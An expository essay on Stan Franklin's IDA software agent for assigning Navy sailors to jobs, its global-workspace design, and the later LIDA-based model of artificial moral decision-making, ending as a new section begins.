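# Stan Franklin's IDA agent and its use as a model of artificial moral decision-making

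## The Navy's assignment problem and the origins of IDA

IDA, short for Intelligent Distribution Agent, was a computer program that a group at the University of Memphis wrote for the United States Navy around 2000 to find sailors their next jobs. It read a sailor's email, looked up the sailor's record and the vacant posts, chose a job to offer and negotiated over it by email. Stan Franklin, who led the work, based the design on a psychological theory of human consciousness. He wanted the program to do a clerk's work and also to serve as a model of how a mind works.

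That second purpose brought a job-assignment program into the study of machine morality. Placing a sailor means weighing the Navy's needs, its rules, the cost of a move and the sailor's own wishes against one another. IDA's design included an explicit procedure for raising a proposal, objecting to it and settling the matter. In 2010 Wendell Wallach, Franklin and Colin Allen published *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making in Human and Artificial Agents*, which describes how a machine could take moral considerations into account through a process of this sort. They built their model on LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), IDA's successor, which added several kinds of learning. Evidence about how well IDA worked therefore bears only indirectly on the moral model.

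Franklin was a mathematician who came to artificial intelligence in mid-career. According to *Academic World of Stan Franklin*, by Graesser, Kugele and Strain, he earned his doctorate in 1963, founded a journal of topology and chaired the mathematics department at Memphis before his interests moved to intelligent systems in the mid-1980s. He helped to found the university's Institute for Intelligent Systems, and in 1995 he published *Artificial Minds*, a book on the newer approaches to AI. He then set out to program a theory developed by the psychologist Bernard Baars.

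### Global workspace theory and "conscious" software

Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988, in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. He held that nearly all mental activity is carried out by many small, specialized processes, which are almost always unconscious and communicate with one another rarely and through narrow channels. For example, a driver deep in conversation with a passenger on a familiar road can steer, keep a distance from the car ahead and change gear without attending to any of it.

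Then a ball bounces out between two parked cars. One process registers the movement, another recognizes a ball, and a third adds that a child may be running after it. Together they form a coalition, a group that competes as a unit for attention, and this time it wins out over the conversation's coalition. The ball and the possible child enter the global workspace, which can hold very little at once, and the workspace broadcasts them to all the other processes. On this theory, that is what it is for the driver to become conscious of the ball. The processes that move the foot to the brake and check the mirror can now use the information.

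Every process receives the broadcast, and the ones that can help respond, so the system does not have to work out in advance which processes will be useful. Franklin's *An Agent Architecture Potentially Capable of Robust Autonomy* (2001) presents this as the theory's answer to "the relevance problem" of finding the right resources for a situation that habit cannot handle.

Franklin's software follows the theory part by part. Each unconscious process is represented by a codelet, a small piece of code with one simple task, which often waits until the conditions for that task arise. Codelets form coalitions that compete, and the program broadcasts the winning coalition's contents to every codelet. Franklin called any software agent that implements the theory "conscious", always in quotation marks, and added, "No claim of sentience is being made." The marks separate the broadcasting role, which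 later writing calls functional consciousness, from subjective experience.

"Autonomous agent" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003), the main account of what IDA could do, defines it as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions may affect what it senses later. Humans and most animals qualify, as do some mobile robots and many computer viruses. Evolution gave animals their agendas and designers build drives into artificial agents, so a program can be fully autonomous in this sense without any control over its goals.

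Franklin wanted IDA to model a mind as well as place sailors, so he treated every design decision as a hypothesis about how people think. He adopted the rule that IDA should use its "consciousness" mechanism wherever a human in the same job would be conscious. When the group observed and questioned the Navy's assignment staff, it found that they became conscious of each needed item in a personnel record separately. The design therefore sent each item through the mechanism separately, even though IDA could easily have pulled them all in a single unconscious routine.

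Franklin himself was unsure how much IDA gained from the mechanism. The theory presents consciousness chiefly as a way to cope with novelty. He expected IDA to receive an occasional message of a kind nobody had planned for, and asked whether its "consciousness" alone could handle one. "I doubt it," he wrote. Some codelet would have to notice the strange message, and others would have to start a suitable response. He thought learning would have to play a part, but at that point it was only planned for IDA.

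### From seminar notices to sailors

The work that led to IDA began with a program for announcing a department's seminars. *Virtual Mattie*, a 1996 paper by Franklin, Graesser and colleagues, described a program that gathered details of the coming week's seminars from their organizers, wrote an announcement and emailed it to a mailing list that it kept up to date. They wanted to know what design would let a program take over an everyday clerical task that involves several activities and a good deal of communication with people.

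Conscious Mattie did the same office work with a new architecture built around a global workspace. It corresponded with organizers in ordinary English, reminded those who were late and warned of time or room conflicts. Its emotion module could register something like guilt over a late announcement and so change the urgency of the program's drives. *Realizing "Consciousness" in Software Agents* (Bogner, 1999), a Navy-funded Memphis dissertation, presents the first design and implementation of Baars's theory in software. Conscious Mattie as a whole took longer, and in 2001 Franklin described it as almost completely coded and expected experiments within a few months.

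The group developed IDA in parallel with Conscious Mattie, before that program was finished and tested, and took most of IDA's mechanisms from it. The first paper on IDA in *Papers*, the publication list of Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group, dates from 1998. Franklin estimated the increase in difficulty from Conscious Mattie to IDA at "orders of magnitude." Conscious Mattie had to recognize about a dozen types of message and could choose its actions one at a time. IDA had to recognize a few dozen types and to deliberate by constructing several possible futures for a sailor and choosing among them.

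### The detailer's task

At the end of each tour of duty, a sailor moves to a new job, which the Navy calls a billet. Navy employees called detailers, who number about 280 according to Franklin, match sailors to billets in a process called distribution. Each detailer works with one community of sailors who share a small set of jobs and a small range of pay grades. Most communities have between 500 and 2,500 members and one to four detailers. IDA's community was the aircraft technicians.

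With more than 300,000 sailors in the Navy, each detailer looked after more than a thousand people. According to *Agent-Based simulation system* (2012), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, the Navy assigned over 100,000 sailors a year with somewhat more than 200 detailers, typically by hand. Each detailer therefore handled several hundred assignments a year, most of which involved some bargaining.

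A detailer has to fill the Navy's vacancies with people who meet each job's requirements, while keeping moving costs low and following about sixty policies, including one on sea duty after shore duty. (Franklin gives the number as ninety in his 2001 paper and does not explain the difference.) Within those limits, the detailer tries to give sailors what they want and to reach an agreement with each of them. If they don't agree, the detailer assigns the sailor a job anyway, but the Navy wanted this to be rare.

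IDA was to do all this by email. Usually the sailor would write first, giving a name, social security number and pay grade and asking for reassignment, often with a preference for a particular base, a type of equipment or more training. If the sailor's rotation date was well under nine months away and no message had come, IDA would write first. It would then look up the sailor's record, search the list of vacant jobs and make an offer. The sailor could accept, ask for another job or a region such as the West Coast, or ask to wait for the next list of vacancies. IDA had to answer each request, give reasons for a refusal and write persuasively. A negotiation might take half a dozen messages.

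Most of this was routine in form, even though every sailor's circumstances differed. The Memphis group had used existing messages to draw up a flow chart of the kinds of message that could arrive and the replies they called for. Franklin described the chart as complex but finite, which made the task feasible with the language processing of the time. IDA looked for surface features in a message and matched them to templates.

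### Testing, redirection and the missing comparison

The original plan covered five years. The group would build IDA for one community, add the ability to write official orders, and then supply each of the other communities with a version containing the knowledge it needed. Two years in, the Navy changed course and asked for a multi-agent system, with a separate software agent for each of more than 300,000 sailors and for each command. These agents would have acted for the separate parties, whereas the original plan had one program taking the detailer's place between the sailor and the Navy. Franklin does not give the Navy's reasons for the change.

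The group agreed to complete IDA and then use its technology in the larger system. In 2001 Franklin still listed writing the orders among IDA's duties. In 2003 he reported that IDA was "capable of automating the entire set of tasks of a human detailer", except for writing the final orders, and called the program complete for the purposes of the new project. He also noted that a few modules in IDA's conceptual model remained unimplemented. The running program thus never quite matched the conceptual model, and papers about IDA often switch between the two without much warning.

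Franklin says plainly that no sailor actually seeking a new job ever dealt with IDA online, and he attributes this to the change of plan. He could report only test sessions in which human detailers played the sailors. The detailers were good judges of the jobs IDA offered, since they would have spotted an unsuitable job or a breach of policy at once. They were probably less useful for testing how well IDA read emails, because they knew what a request for reassignment normally looks like and none of them faced a move across the country. Template matching tends to fail on the frightened, angry or rambling emails a real sailor might send.

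Franklin's 2003 paper describes how a typical exchange would go, but it does not give the number of test sessions or how often the detailers approved of IDA's offers. IDA was hard to evaluate partly because the Navy had no established protocol for evaluating its human detailers, as Franklin had pointed out in 2001. Evaluators could at least judge Conscious Mattie as they would a secretary, for example by whether its announcements were accurate and went out on time. For IDA there was no agreed standard of a good assignment, and in 2001 the plan for evaluating it was still unwritten.

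The closest thing to a measurement concerns one component, the module that rates how well a job suits a sailor. Kelemen, Franklin and Liang worked on it in *Learning High Quality Decisions with Neural Networks in "Conscious" Software Agents* (2005). They regarded detailers' decisions as subjective and indeterminate, so standard optimization did not fit the problem well, because it needs a stated quantity to maximize and detailers had none to state. They had the module learn instead, and compared several methods. A multilayer perceptron (a neural network whose units are arranged in layers) and a support vector machine (which separates two classes of cases by the widest possible margin) did best, with "highly accurate classification and encouraging prediction", according to the study's summary.

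Good results of that kind would show that a program can pick up regularities in such decisions, but not how the complete agent performed when it read an email, checked the dates, weighed the proposals and bargained. Agreement with detailers also would not establish that the assignments were good, because the detailers' own decisions were so subjective. No known publication compares the whole agent's choices with those of detailers for the same sailors and vacancies. Lee McCauley and Franklin's 2002 paper, *A Large-Scale Multi-Agent System for Navy Personnel Distribution*, deals with the system that was to replace the original plan.

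On this evidence, IDA is better described as a working prototype than as a system in service, though later descriptions can suggest the latter. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin et al., 2005) uses the present tense, saying that IDA "performs a real-world personnel task for the US Navy". The task was real, and the 2003 account gives good reason to think that the program could carry out most of its steps. But Franklin also reported in 2003 that there were no interactions with sailors seeking reassignment to describe.

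The multi-agent project had produced its first demonstrable product by 2003, after a year's work. *Computational efficiencies for multi-agents* (Liebowitz and Simien, 2005) describes a web-based multi-agent system for sailor assignment that the Navy's personnel research laboratory was still developing. The assignment problem was still open in 2022, when CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, presented a new algorithm for assigning enlisted sailors, in which sailors score the available jobs and commands score the available sailors. The same document offers a method for generating synthetic preferences.

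## How IDA chose a job and negotiated it

Suppose an aircraft technician emails IDA to say that her rotation date is coming up and she would like a job near San Diego. The steps IDA would take with her message come from the Memphis group's accounts of the program.

IDA received the message as a string of characters. It got from there to a job offer by repeating one routine many times. Something new appeared in the workspace, IDA's working memory. A codelet brought it to "consciousness", and the resulting broadcast set off an action, which usually put something else in the workspace.

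### From an email to an action

To read IDA's email, the group adapted Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell wrote to solve analogy puzzles. Its knowledge is stored in a slipnet, a network whose nodes stand for things the program can recognize and whose links pass activation between related nodes. Perceptual codelets each scan the text for one kind of feature and activate the matching nodes. Activation spreads until the network settles, and the most active nodes determine the interpretation. According to Franklin's *Perceptual Memory and Learning* (2005), IDA would identify the sender's name and social security number in a message like the technician's and classify the message as the "please-find-job" type.

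Franklin was willing to call this understanding. He compared IDA to a clerk who sends out the notice for a seminar on "Compact Operators on Banach Spaces" without knowing what a Banach space is. The clerk understands the organizer's request well enough to carry it out. That seems a fair standard for routine requests. But if the technician explained that she wanted San Diego because her father was ill there, this would have no effect on IDA unless the designers had provided codelets and nodes for it.

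The perception module wrote its results to the workspace, where items faded with time. Each new item also served as a cue to long-term memory. For this, IDA used sparse distributed memory, a design by Pentti Kanerva that can recall an item from an incomplete or garbled version of it. As Franklin et al. describe it, every item is a string of 1,000 ones and zeros. That allows 2^1000 possible addresses, and the memory uses a random sample of about a million. The program stores each item at every location whose address differs from the item's own in fewer than a set number of digits, roughly a thousand locations in all. Each location has 1,000 counters, one for each digit. A one raises the counter and a zero lowers it, within a range of −40 to 40.

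To recall something, the program looks at the locations near the cue and sets each digit to the most common value among them. It can then use the answer as a new cue and repeat the process until the answer stops changing. In this way, the technician's message could bring back earlier dealings with her. But similar events blur together, which is a problem for a program that conducts one similar negotiation after another. The group therefore designed an additional memory for recent events, whose contents would fade within hours or a day.

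Each attention codelet monitored the workspace for a particular kind of situation. When it found one, it raised its own activation and formed a coalition with the codelets that carried the details. A component called the spotlight controller chose the coalition with the highest average activation, and IDA broadcast that coalition's contents to every codelet.

After the broadcast, codelets that could use the information set up a behavior stream, a partial plan such as the steps for looking up a personnel record. They filled in its variables, in this case the technician's social security number, and sent activation to its behaviors. A behavior net, a mechanism Pattie Maes published in 1989, then chose which behavior to run. Each behavior in the net has preconditions and a list of what it will make true or false. It gains activation when it suits the current situation, when it would satisfy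 one of the agent's built-in drives, and when related behaviors pass activation to it. Conflicting behaviors can reduce its activation. At each step the net runs the behavior with the highest activation, provided that its preconditions hold and its activation is above a threshold. For instance, IDA could not look up the technician's record until it had the social security number.

One pass through this sequence is called a cognitive cycle. Franklin suspected that people go through five to ten a second. IDA needed many cycles to handle one email because it brought each item of the sailor's record to "consciousness" separately.

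### Scoring the jobs

Once the technician's record was in the workspace, IDA searched the Navy's list of vacancies. It made a short list of the jobs that met its hard constraints, the conditions a job had to meet to be considered. A constraint satisfaction module then gave each remaining job a fitness value. Kelemen and colleagues write that this module did "the bulk of the decision making" and aimed to maximize the "happiness" of both the Navy and the sailor.

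Franklin's 2003 case study describes the calculation in words. For each issue, such as moving costs, and each policy, such as sea duty after shore duty, a function measures how suitable the job is in that one respect. A coefficient gives the relative importance of the issue or policy, and the weighted sum is the job's fitness for this sailor at this time. In symbols:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here each f is a suitability score and each w is its weight. IDA sent the scores one at a time through "consciousness" and into the workspace, then computed the total.

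In an invented example, the formula has three terms, with weights of 0.5 for Navy policy, 0.3 for moving cost and 0.2 for the sailor's preference. A high cost score means a cheap move.

| | Policy (0.5) | Cost (0.3) | Preference (0.2) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.73 |
| Job B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.72 |

Job A fits policy better and is closer to what the technician asked for, but Job B scores nearly the same overall because it is much cheaper for the Navy.

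A weighted sum lets a good score in one respect make up for a bad score in another. That is reasonable for cost and preference, which people often trade off against each other. It makes less sense for policies, because a cheap enough move could then outweigh a policy violation. Hard constraints avoid this problem because the search excludes any job that violates one, however well it scores otherwise. Franklin's case study does not specify which of the sixty or so policies IDA treated as hard constraints and which it only weighed.

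### Making the dates fit

A sailor may be unable to reach even a well-suited job in time, so IDA built a scenario for each job on the short list, from the best fit down. Franklin calls this deliberation, meaning that IDA constructs possible courses of events and chooses among them.

A scenario begins with a date when the sailor leaves the present job. It adds leave, a training course if the new job requires one, and travel time to get an arrival date. If that date falls within the window set for the new job, the "gap" is zero. Each month early or late adds one to the gap.

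Suppose that job A needs someone to arrive in October. If the technician leaves on June 1, takes thirty days of leave, spends thirty days on a course and travels for four days, she arrives in early August, and the gap is two months. If the technician's rotation window allowed it, IDA could try again with a departure on August 1, which would bring her there in early October and reduce the gap to zero. After several failed attempts with different dates, IDA could give up on the job, even if it was the fittest one.

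IDA evaluated the surviving scenarios by their gaps and by their moving and training costs. Moving cost was already part of the fitness value, so it was now counted twice, and it could count again in the final choice. The weight on moving cost in the fitness formula therefore did not show how much priority IDA gave to saving the Navy money.

### Proposals, objections and the timekeeper

Franklin based IDA's final choice on William James's ideomotor theory of voluntary action, from *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). In Franklin's paraphrase, we act on any idea for an action that comes to mind, unless it provokes an opposing idea or a counterproposal. A person in bed who thinks of getting up does so, unless the thought of the cold room intervenes. The theory does not require a separate faculty of will that examines the options and orders the action. Baars had adopted it as part of global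 workspace theory, and Franklin built a mechanism for it in IDA.

Franklin's *IDA on Will* (2002) distinguishes voluntary action from action that is only "consciously mediated". When IDA looked up a record after a broadcast, the broadcast helped to bring about the action, but the behavior net selected it without any further "conscious" step. In a voluntary action, the decision itself goes through "consciousness", since both the proposal to act and any objection to it are broadcast. Franklin had IDA use this procedure to decide which job to offer.

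IDA had several proposing codelets, each with its own preferences about matters such as fitness, moving cost, priority and the gap. A codelet chose the job that best matched its preferences and tried to bring the proposal to "consciousness". After the proposal was broadcast, a timekeeper codelet waited for a set time, then marked the job as one to offer unless another codelet had objected or proposed a different job.

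In the example, suppose that jobs A and B both have workable dates. One codelet considers only total fitness and proposes A, which scores 0.73 to B's 0.72. Another gives moving cost a weight of 0.8 and fitness a weight of 0.2, and proposes B, which scores 0.86 to A's 0.47. If the second codelet's proposal reaches "consciousness" first and nothing opposes it in time, IDA offers B, although A has the higher fitness. This codelet would prefer B whatever the two fitness values were, because the difference in moving cost outweighs any possible difference in fitness at a weight of 0.2. Only opposition from another codelet can stop such a lopsided preference from deciding the offer.

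The two codelets could also keep proposing A and B in turn forever, but the design has two working safeguards against this. Each time a codelet repeats a proposal, it has less activation and so is less likely to reach "consciousness". The timekeeper also "loses patience", as Franklin puts it, and shortens the time that a proposal has to stand unopposed. Both safeguards also apply when a proposal alternates with an objection. If codelets object to one job and propose no other, IDA can go on building scenarios to look for a job that meets no objection.

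A few more invented numbers complete the example. According to Franklin et al., an attention codelet gains activation in proportion to how well its preferences are satisfied, so suppose the cost codelet starts at 0.86 and the fitness codelet at 0.73. Suppose also that each broadcast of a proposal reduces its codelet's activation by a fifth, and that a coalition about an unrelated matter has an activation of 0.5. The cost codelet proposes B first, at 0.86. The fitness codelet then proposes A at 0.73, and the broadcasts continue with B at 0.69, A at 0.58 and B at 0.55. The fitness codelet's activation is now 0.47, so the unrelated coalition wins the next broadcast. If the timekeeper's shortened limit runs out before the fitness codelet can propose A again, IDA offers B.

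The procedure always favors a proposal that outlasts its rivals, which may not be the best one. Job B won here because it satisfied a narrow preference very well, while job A satisfied a broad one fairly well. Franklin wanted IDA to model how people decide as well as to place sailors, and people sometimes settle a question because they have run out of objections. If IDA were meant only to place sailors, the procedure would look like a defect, since IDA had already computed a fitness value and could have offered the job at the top of the list. Franklin (2003) reports in *IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System* that detailers who watched IDA at work typically nodded and said, "Yes, that's how I do it." Their reaction is encouraging evidence for the steps they could see and the jobs IDA chose, but weak evidence for the codelets, because detailers can't observe the corresponding processes in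 their own heads.

Franklin also planned a third safeguard, a metacognitive module that would supervise the whole process and, "in principle", step in "if things get too bad". Conscious Mattie's design also had a metacognitive module, which Franklin's 2001 paper describes as interrupting oscillation and keeping the agent on task.

*IDA on Will* applies the mechanism to Benjamin Libet's well-known data on the brain. Libet had found that an electrical change, the readiness potential, begins about 550 milliseconds before a freely chosen movement, while people become aware of the intention to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain decides first and that conscious will is an illusion. Franklin suggested that the readiness potential marks the moment when a codelet makes a proposal. The proposal then takes 350 to 400 milliseconds to reach consciousness,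 and the timekeeper waits for objections during the last 200. On this reading, the decision comes at the end, after a conscious stage in which something could still have stopped it.

The order of events fits, but Franklin asked why the proposal should take almost twice as long to reach consciousness as the timekeeper takes to do its part. His answer was that the first pass has to set up a behavior stream for the decision, which the second pass can reuse. But in IDA the broadcast comes before the stream is set up, and Franklin identified consciousness with the broadcast. The extra time would therefore come after the proposal became conscious, and so would not explain the delay. He left this as an open question about people.

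### The reply and the next round

After IDA chose a job, it wrote to the sailor. It "consciously" chose a suitable script, filled in the details and occasionally adjusted the wording. If the sailor turned the offer down and asked for a particular job, IDA first had to work out the context of the reply. It then scored the requested job and built scenarios for it as before, and used the same procedure of proposals and objections to decide whether to grant it.

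Franklin's April 2003 article illustrates such a negotiation with a sailor who wants to be near San Diego. The sailor asks for a job at the El Toro Marine base, and IDA refuses because he must go to sea and a temporary posting will not count. He asks to wait two weeks for the next list of jobs, and IDA agrees. After about a dozen messages over a couple of months, he accepts a job aboard a ship based in San Diego. The policy on sea duty seems to be a fixed rule here, and his preference decides among the jobs that remain. Since no real sailor used IDA, the exchange shows only what the designers intended.

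### What ran and what was only designed

Most of the steps above were part of the running program as well as the conceptual model. *IDA on Will* lists perception, working memory, associative memory, action selection, deliberation, language generation and voluntary action selection among the program's modules. In 2003 the program needed the most powerful processor generally available and nearly all the memory a machine could hold.

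| Part of IDA | Mechanism | Status, 2002 to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Copycat-like network | Running, without learning |
| Long-term memory | Sparse distributed memory | Running |
| Memory for recent events | Sparse distributed memory with decay | Designed |
| "Consciousness" | Attention codelets, coalitions, broadcast | Running |
| Action selection | Behavior net | Running |
| Job fitness | Weighted sum | Running |
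| Deliberation | Scenarios with dates and costs | Running |
| Voluntary choice | Proposing codelets and timekeeper | Running |
| Emotions in decisions | Neural networks | Designed |
| Supervision of deliberation | Fuzzy classifiers | "In principle" |
| Solving new kinds of problem | Partial planning over several cycles | Designed |

In his case study, Franklin promises to leave out modules that the group had not yet implemented, but he describes the memory for recent events as if it worked. His April 2003 article lists that memory among the features that still needed "coding and testing".

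Learning and feelings are the most important parts of the conceptual model that the running program lacked. In 2005 Franklin called the running agent "almost entirely handcrafted", with "essentially no learning". In the conceptual model, feelings affect almost every step of the cognitive cycle. They improve a coalition's chances of reaching "consciousness", help to set goals and determine how firmly the agent remembers an event. The running program had built-in drives but no feelings.

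### Where the values came from

IDA made choices that mattered to people, but it had no module for moral reasoning. Its values came from its designers and the Navy, through the hard constraints, the scoring functions and their weights, the drives, and the preference patterns of the proposing codelets. Kelemen and colleagues tested neural networks that learned from detailers' decisions. If IDA had used these networks, some of its values would have come from the detailers instead, including any priorities they might not have wanted to defend.

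Small changes in the weights can reverse the ranking of two jobs. In the invented example, shifting 0.05 from the sailor's preference to moving cost gives weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. Job A's fitness falls to 0.71 and job B's rises to 0.74, so job B now ranks first. Choosing between 0.2 and 0.15 for the sailor's preference means judging what the Navy owes its people, and someone had to make that judgment before IDA could calculate any job's fitness.

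A proposing codelet could object that a job cost too much or left too large a gap, but nobody had written a codelet to object that the Navy's policy was unfair to this sailor or that the weight on cost was too high. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, the 2010 paper by Wallach, Franklin and Allen, adds moral rules and feelings to the process.

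## The 2010 model of moral decision-making

Wallach, Franklin and Allen set out to show that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision. They allowed that some kinds of moral decision might need extra machinery, which they did not try to design. They also thought that philosophers and cognitive scientists had focused too much on single ingredients of moral judgment, such as reasoning, sentiment or intuition. Building a moral agent requires knowing how these ingredients work together, and there was very little research on that. The 2010 paper gives the fullest version of their account, and an earlier version appears in chapter 11 of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009).

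Under the 2010 model, a moral agent based on LIDA had to consider "as much ethically relevant information as possible in the time available". It did not have to follow any ethical theory perfectly. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, counted any choice that takes account of its effects on others as a moral decision.

### Top-down and bottom-up ethics

In a top-down approach, designers start from an ethical theory or a list of rules and work out how a computer could follow it. They might use the Ten Commandments, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, or utilitarianism, the theory that an agent should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. In a bottom-up approach, the agent acquires its values through learning or a process modeled on evolution. These values take the form of habits and emotional responses that nobody needs to have written down.

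In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) explained why neither rules nor learned responses satisfied him. Rules make an agent's commitments explicit and can be used to explain its decisions afterward. But it is hard to write rules specific enough for every circumstance. One of Allen's examples is "never borrow a tool without asking", which a robot should usually obey, though we would want it to take a neighbor's ladder during a fire. Following a rule may also take more information than anybody could gather. Learned responses cope better with new situations, but in a complex system it is often unclear why a particular response occurred.

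Allen therefore wanted both trained responses, which would handle most situations quickly, and principles, which would check those responses, often after the event. LIDA suited this plan because it already combined quick choices, made in a single cognitive cycle, with volitional decisions that take many cycles.

Allen also thought that principles conflict, and he knew of no higher principle that settles every conflict. Duties, consequences and dispositions all count, and none always comes first. A model that accepts this needs some other way to reach a decision. LIDA uses a competition for "consciousness", and activation determines what wins.

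In the same interview, Allen distinguished operational morality, where the designers decide in advance what is acceptable, from functional morality, where the machine itself has some capacity to make moral judgments. IDA had at most operational morality. The 2010 model describes how a successor might acquire functional morality.

### What LIDA added to IDA

LIDA's designers planned for it to learn in four ways. Perceptual learning would let it recognize new objects and categories, episodic learning would store events, procedural learning would add new actions and improve existing ones, and attentional learning would teach it what to notice. After each broadcast, the agent would store new material freely, and anything that later experience did not reinforce would decay. In 2010 the group had not designed attentional learning and was still implementing the other three. In *LIDA*, Franklin,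 Madl and colleagues (2013) still described learning as "mostly conceptual".

Feelings supply all of a LIDA agent's motivation. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory, the network the agent uses to recognize things, and has a valence that is always positive or always negative. For example, distress at running out of air and relief at the next breath are separate nodes. A node's activation represents the feeling's current strength. If a feeling reaches "consciousness" and is among the conditions for a stored action, it makes the agent more likely to choose that action. Stronger feelings increase learning until they become strong enough to interfere with it.

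An agent comes to value or shun something by linking a feeling to it. A link between copying software and shame works as a value even if the agent has no rule about copying. Wallach and colleagues note that negative feelings can also attach automatically to people outside the agent's group, which can lead to prejudice, and they wanted top-down principles to weaken such links. They also asked whether a number that stands for a feeling would have the full effect of a feeling in the body, but left the question open.

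LIDA's designers estimate that each cognitive cycle takes roughly 300 milliseconds. The cycles overlap, although their broadcasts happen one at a time. A new cycle can start every 100 to 200 milliseconds, which gives Franklin's figure of five to ten cycles a second.

The evidence for this timing comes mainly from brain research. Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, drew on recordings of electrical activity in the brain and on experiments that disrupt it with magnetic pulses. They estimated that people recognize a simple stimulus in 80 to 100 milliseconds and become conscious of it after 200 to 280. Selecting an action takes another 60 to 110 milliseconds, so the whole cycle takes 260 to 390. They also built a LIDA agent that presses a button when a light turns green. Its reaction time averaged 283 milliseconds over thirty trials, compared with about 200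 for people. They attributed the difference mainly to people's ability to anticipate the light.

The agent's result only weakly supports the model, since Madl and colleagues had tuned the agent's timing to the human data. They called their figures working estimates from very simple tasks and said that the agreement did not prove the theory. *Embodied Intelligence*, a later paper on LIDA, gives a wider range of 200 to 500 milliseconds. The exact figure makes little difference to the moral model, because at five to ten cycles a second, even three seconds of thought would allow fifteen to thirty broadcasts.

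### The Photoshop case

The main example in the 2010 paper is a small temptation. An employee has become comfortable with Photoshop, an expensive program that the company licenses, and feels an urge to copy it to a computer at home. The employee first thinks that copying it would be illegal and would be stealing, then counters that most of the use would be for work that benefits the company, even if some would be for personal projects.

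In LIDA, this argument starts when a proposer codelet brings the idea of copying to "consciousness". The broadcast sets off a deliberation routine, which creates a timekeeper like IDA's and starts its timer. The routine also writes the proposal into the workspace, where it cues long-term memory. Because the agent already associates copying with stealing, the cue retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector codelet then forms a coalition whose content is "don't copy Photoshop; that would be stealing". Once this coalition reaches "consciousness", the agent stops and resets the timer.

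Next, a supporter codelet, which looks for points in a proposal's favor, brings up the work for the company, and the timer restarts. Supporters and objectors can also use a rule as a reason. More objections and replies may follow in later cycles. If the timer runs out while the proposal is unopposed, copying gets a high activation, and the agent carries it out unless an emergency intervenes.

None of these steps is specific to moral decisions. Wallach and colleagues describe the same procedure for a thirsty person who thinks of orange juice, objects that it is too sweet, thinks of a beer and objects that it is too early in the day. This supports their main claim as far as the mechanism is concerned. But in the Photoshop case, the agent must already associate copying with stealing, or the proposal would not retrieve the rule. People who disagree about copying software may well disagree about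 whether it is stealing. The model describes how an agent's existing view on that question enters a decision, but offers much less guidance on how the agent should form that view.

Wallach and colleagues expected an agent to act without deliberating most of the time, and to deliberate mainly when a situation seemed new. For instance, if the license allows a second installation at home, an agent that often meets this situation can learn to copy the program in a single cycle, but only after deciding to do so through deliberation at least once.

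A rule can also become automatic. Each time the rule against stealing reaches "consciousness" in a case like this, the agent can learn from it. Eventually it may form a node for a narrower rule, "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", with links to negative feelings. The agent then perceives this rule together with the temptation, and the node inhibits the codelets that would have proposed copying, so the idea no longer occurs to the employee and doesn't have to be resisted.

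That is a plausible account of how a scruple becomes automatic, but bad choices can become habits in a similar way. If the employee finds an excuse for copying Photoshop, and no objection comes to mind the next few times, LIDA's procedural learning could turn copying into a habit too.

### Strength and reasons

Invented numbers can illustrate what decides the argument. Suppose a codelet can reach "consciousness" only while its activation is at least 0.3, and loses 0.1 each time it does. The proposal and the objection take turns, and the timer lets the proposal through the first time no objection follows it. The employee might have a strong urge and a weak scruple, or the reverse.

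| Round | Strong urge: proposal | Strong urge: objection | Strong scruple: proposal | Strong scruple: objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2, too weak | 0.2, too weak | 0.6 |
| Result | Copies Photoshop | | Does not copy it | |

When the urge is strong, the objection runs out after three rounds, so the fourth proposal meets no objection. When the scruple is strong, the proposal runs out first. Wallach and colleagues expected a strong objection to push the agent toward more creative proposals as well. For example, the employee might think of asking the company to pay for a second license.

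Supporters can change the result. Suppose the employee has the strong scruple, but the proposal also has a supporter that starts at 0.7, and the objection has to counter both. The proposal can reach "consciousness" three times and the supporter five, for a total of eight, but the objection can do so only seven times. The employee therefore copies Photoshop, even though no new consideration has come up since the supporter's first turn. On these assumptions, an agent with enough excuses could overcome a strong principle merely by repeating them.

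The calculation never uses the content of the proposal or the objection. The result would be the same if the question were whether orange juice is too sweet. A critic could therefore say that LIDA measures the strength of considerations but does not weigh them as reasons. An objection loses activation every time it reaches "consciousness", even if it has not been answered. The point about work for the company does not rebut the charge of stealing, yet it helps the proposal by giving it more time.

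In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues granted that a process like this could be a mere battle of urges, but argued that it is deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. They added that strong constraints, such as the one against killing, can have high activation because they are linked to shame or fear, and so are not easy to override.

The reply seems right but incomplete. "That would be stealing" is a reason in a way that a pang of hunger is not. But in good deliberation, better reasons also tend to win because they are better. In LIDA this would happen only if better reasons had higher activation, and activation depends heavily on feelings and past reinforcement. The same procedure would tend to produce good decisions in an agent that had learned to be ashamed of the right things, and bad decisions in one that had learned to be ashamed of the wrong things. The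 same may be true of people, so this is less of a problem for LIDA as a model of human decisions than as a design for a machine we could trust.

Deadlines make the problem worse because a codelet that watches for an approaching deadline can keep shortening the timer, so the agent may decide before it has dealt with every objection. A shorter timer always favors the proposal, which has to stand unopposed for less time, so an agent near a deadline is more likely to do whatever it has just thought of doing.

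### Imagining outcomes and learning from them

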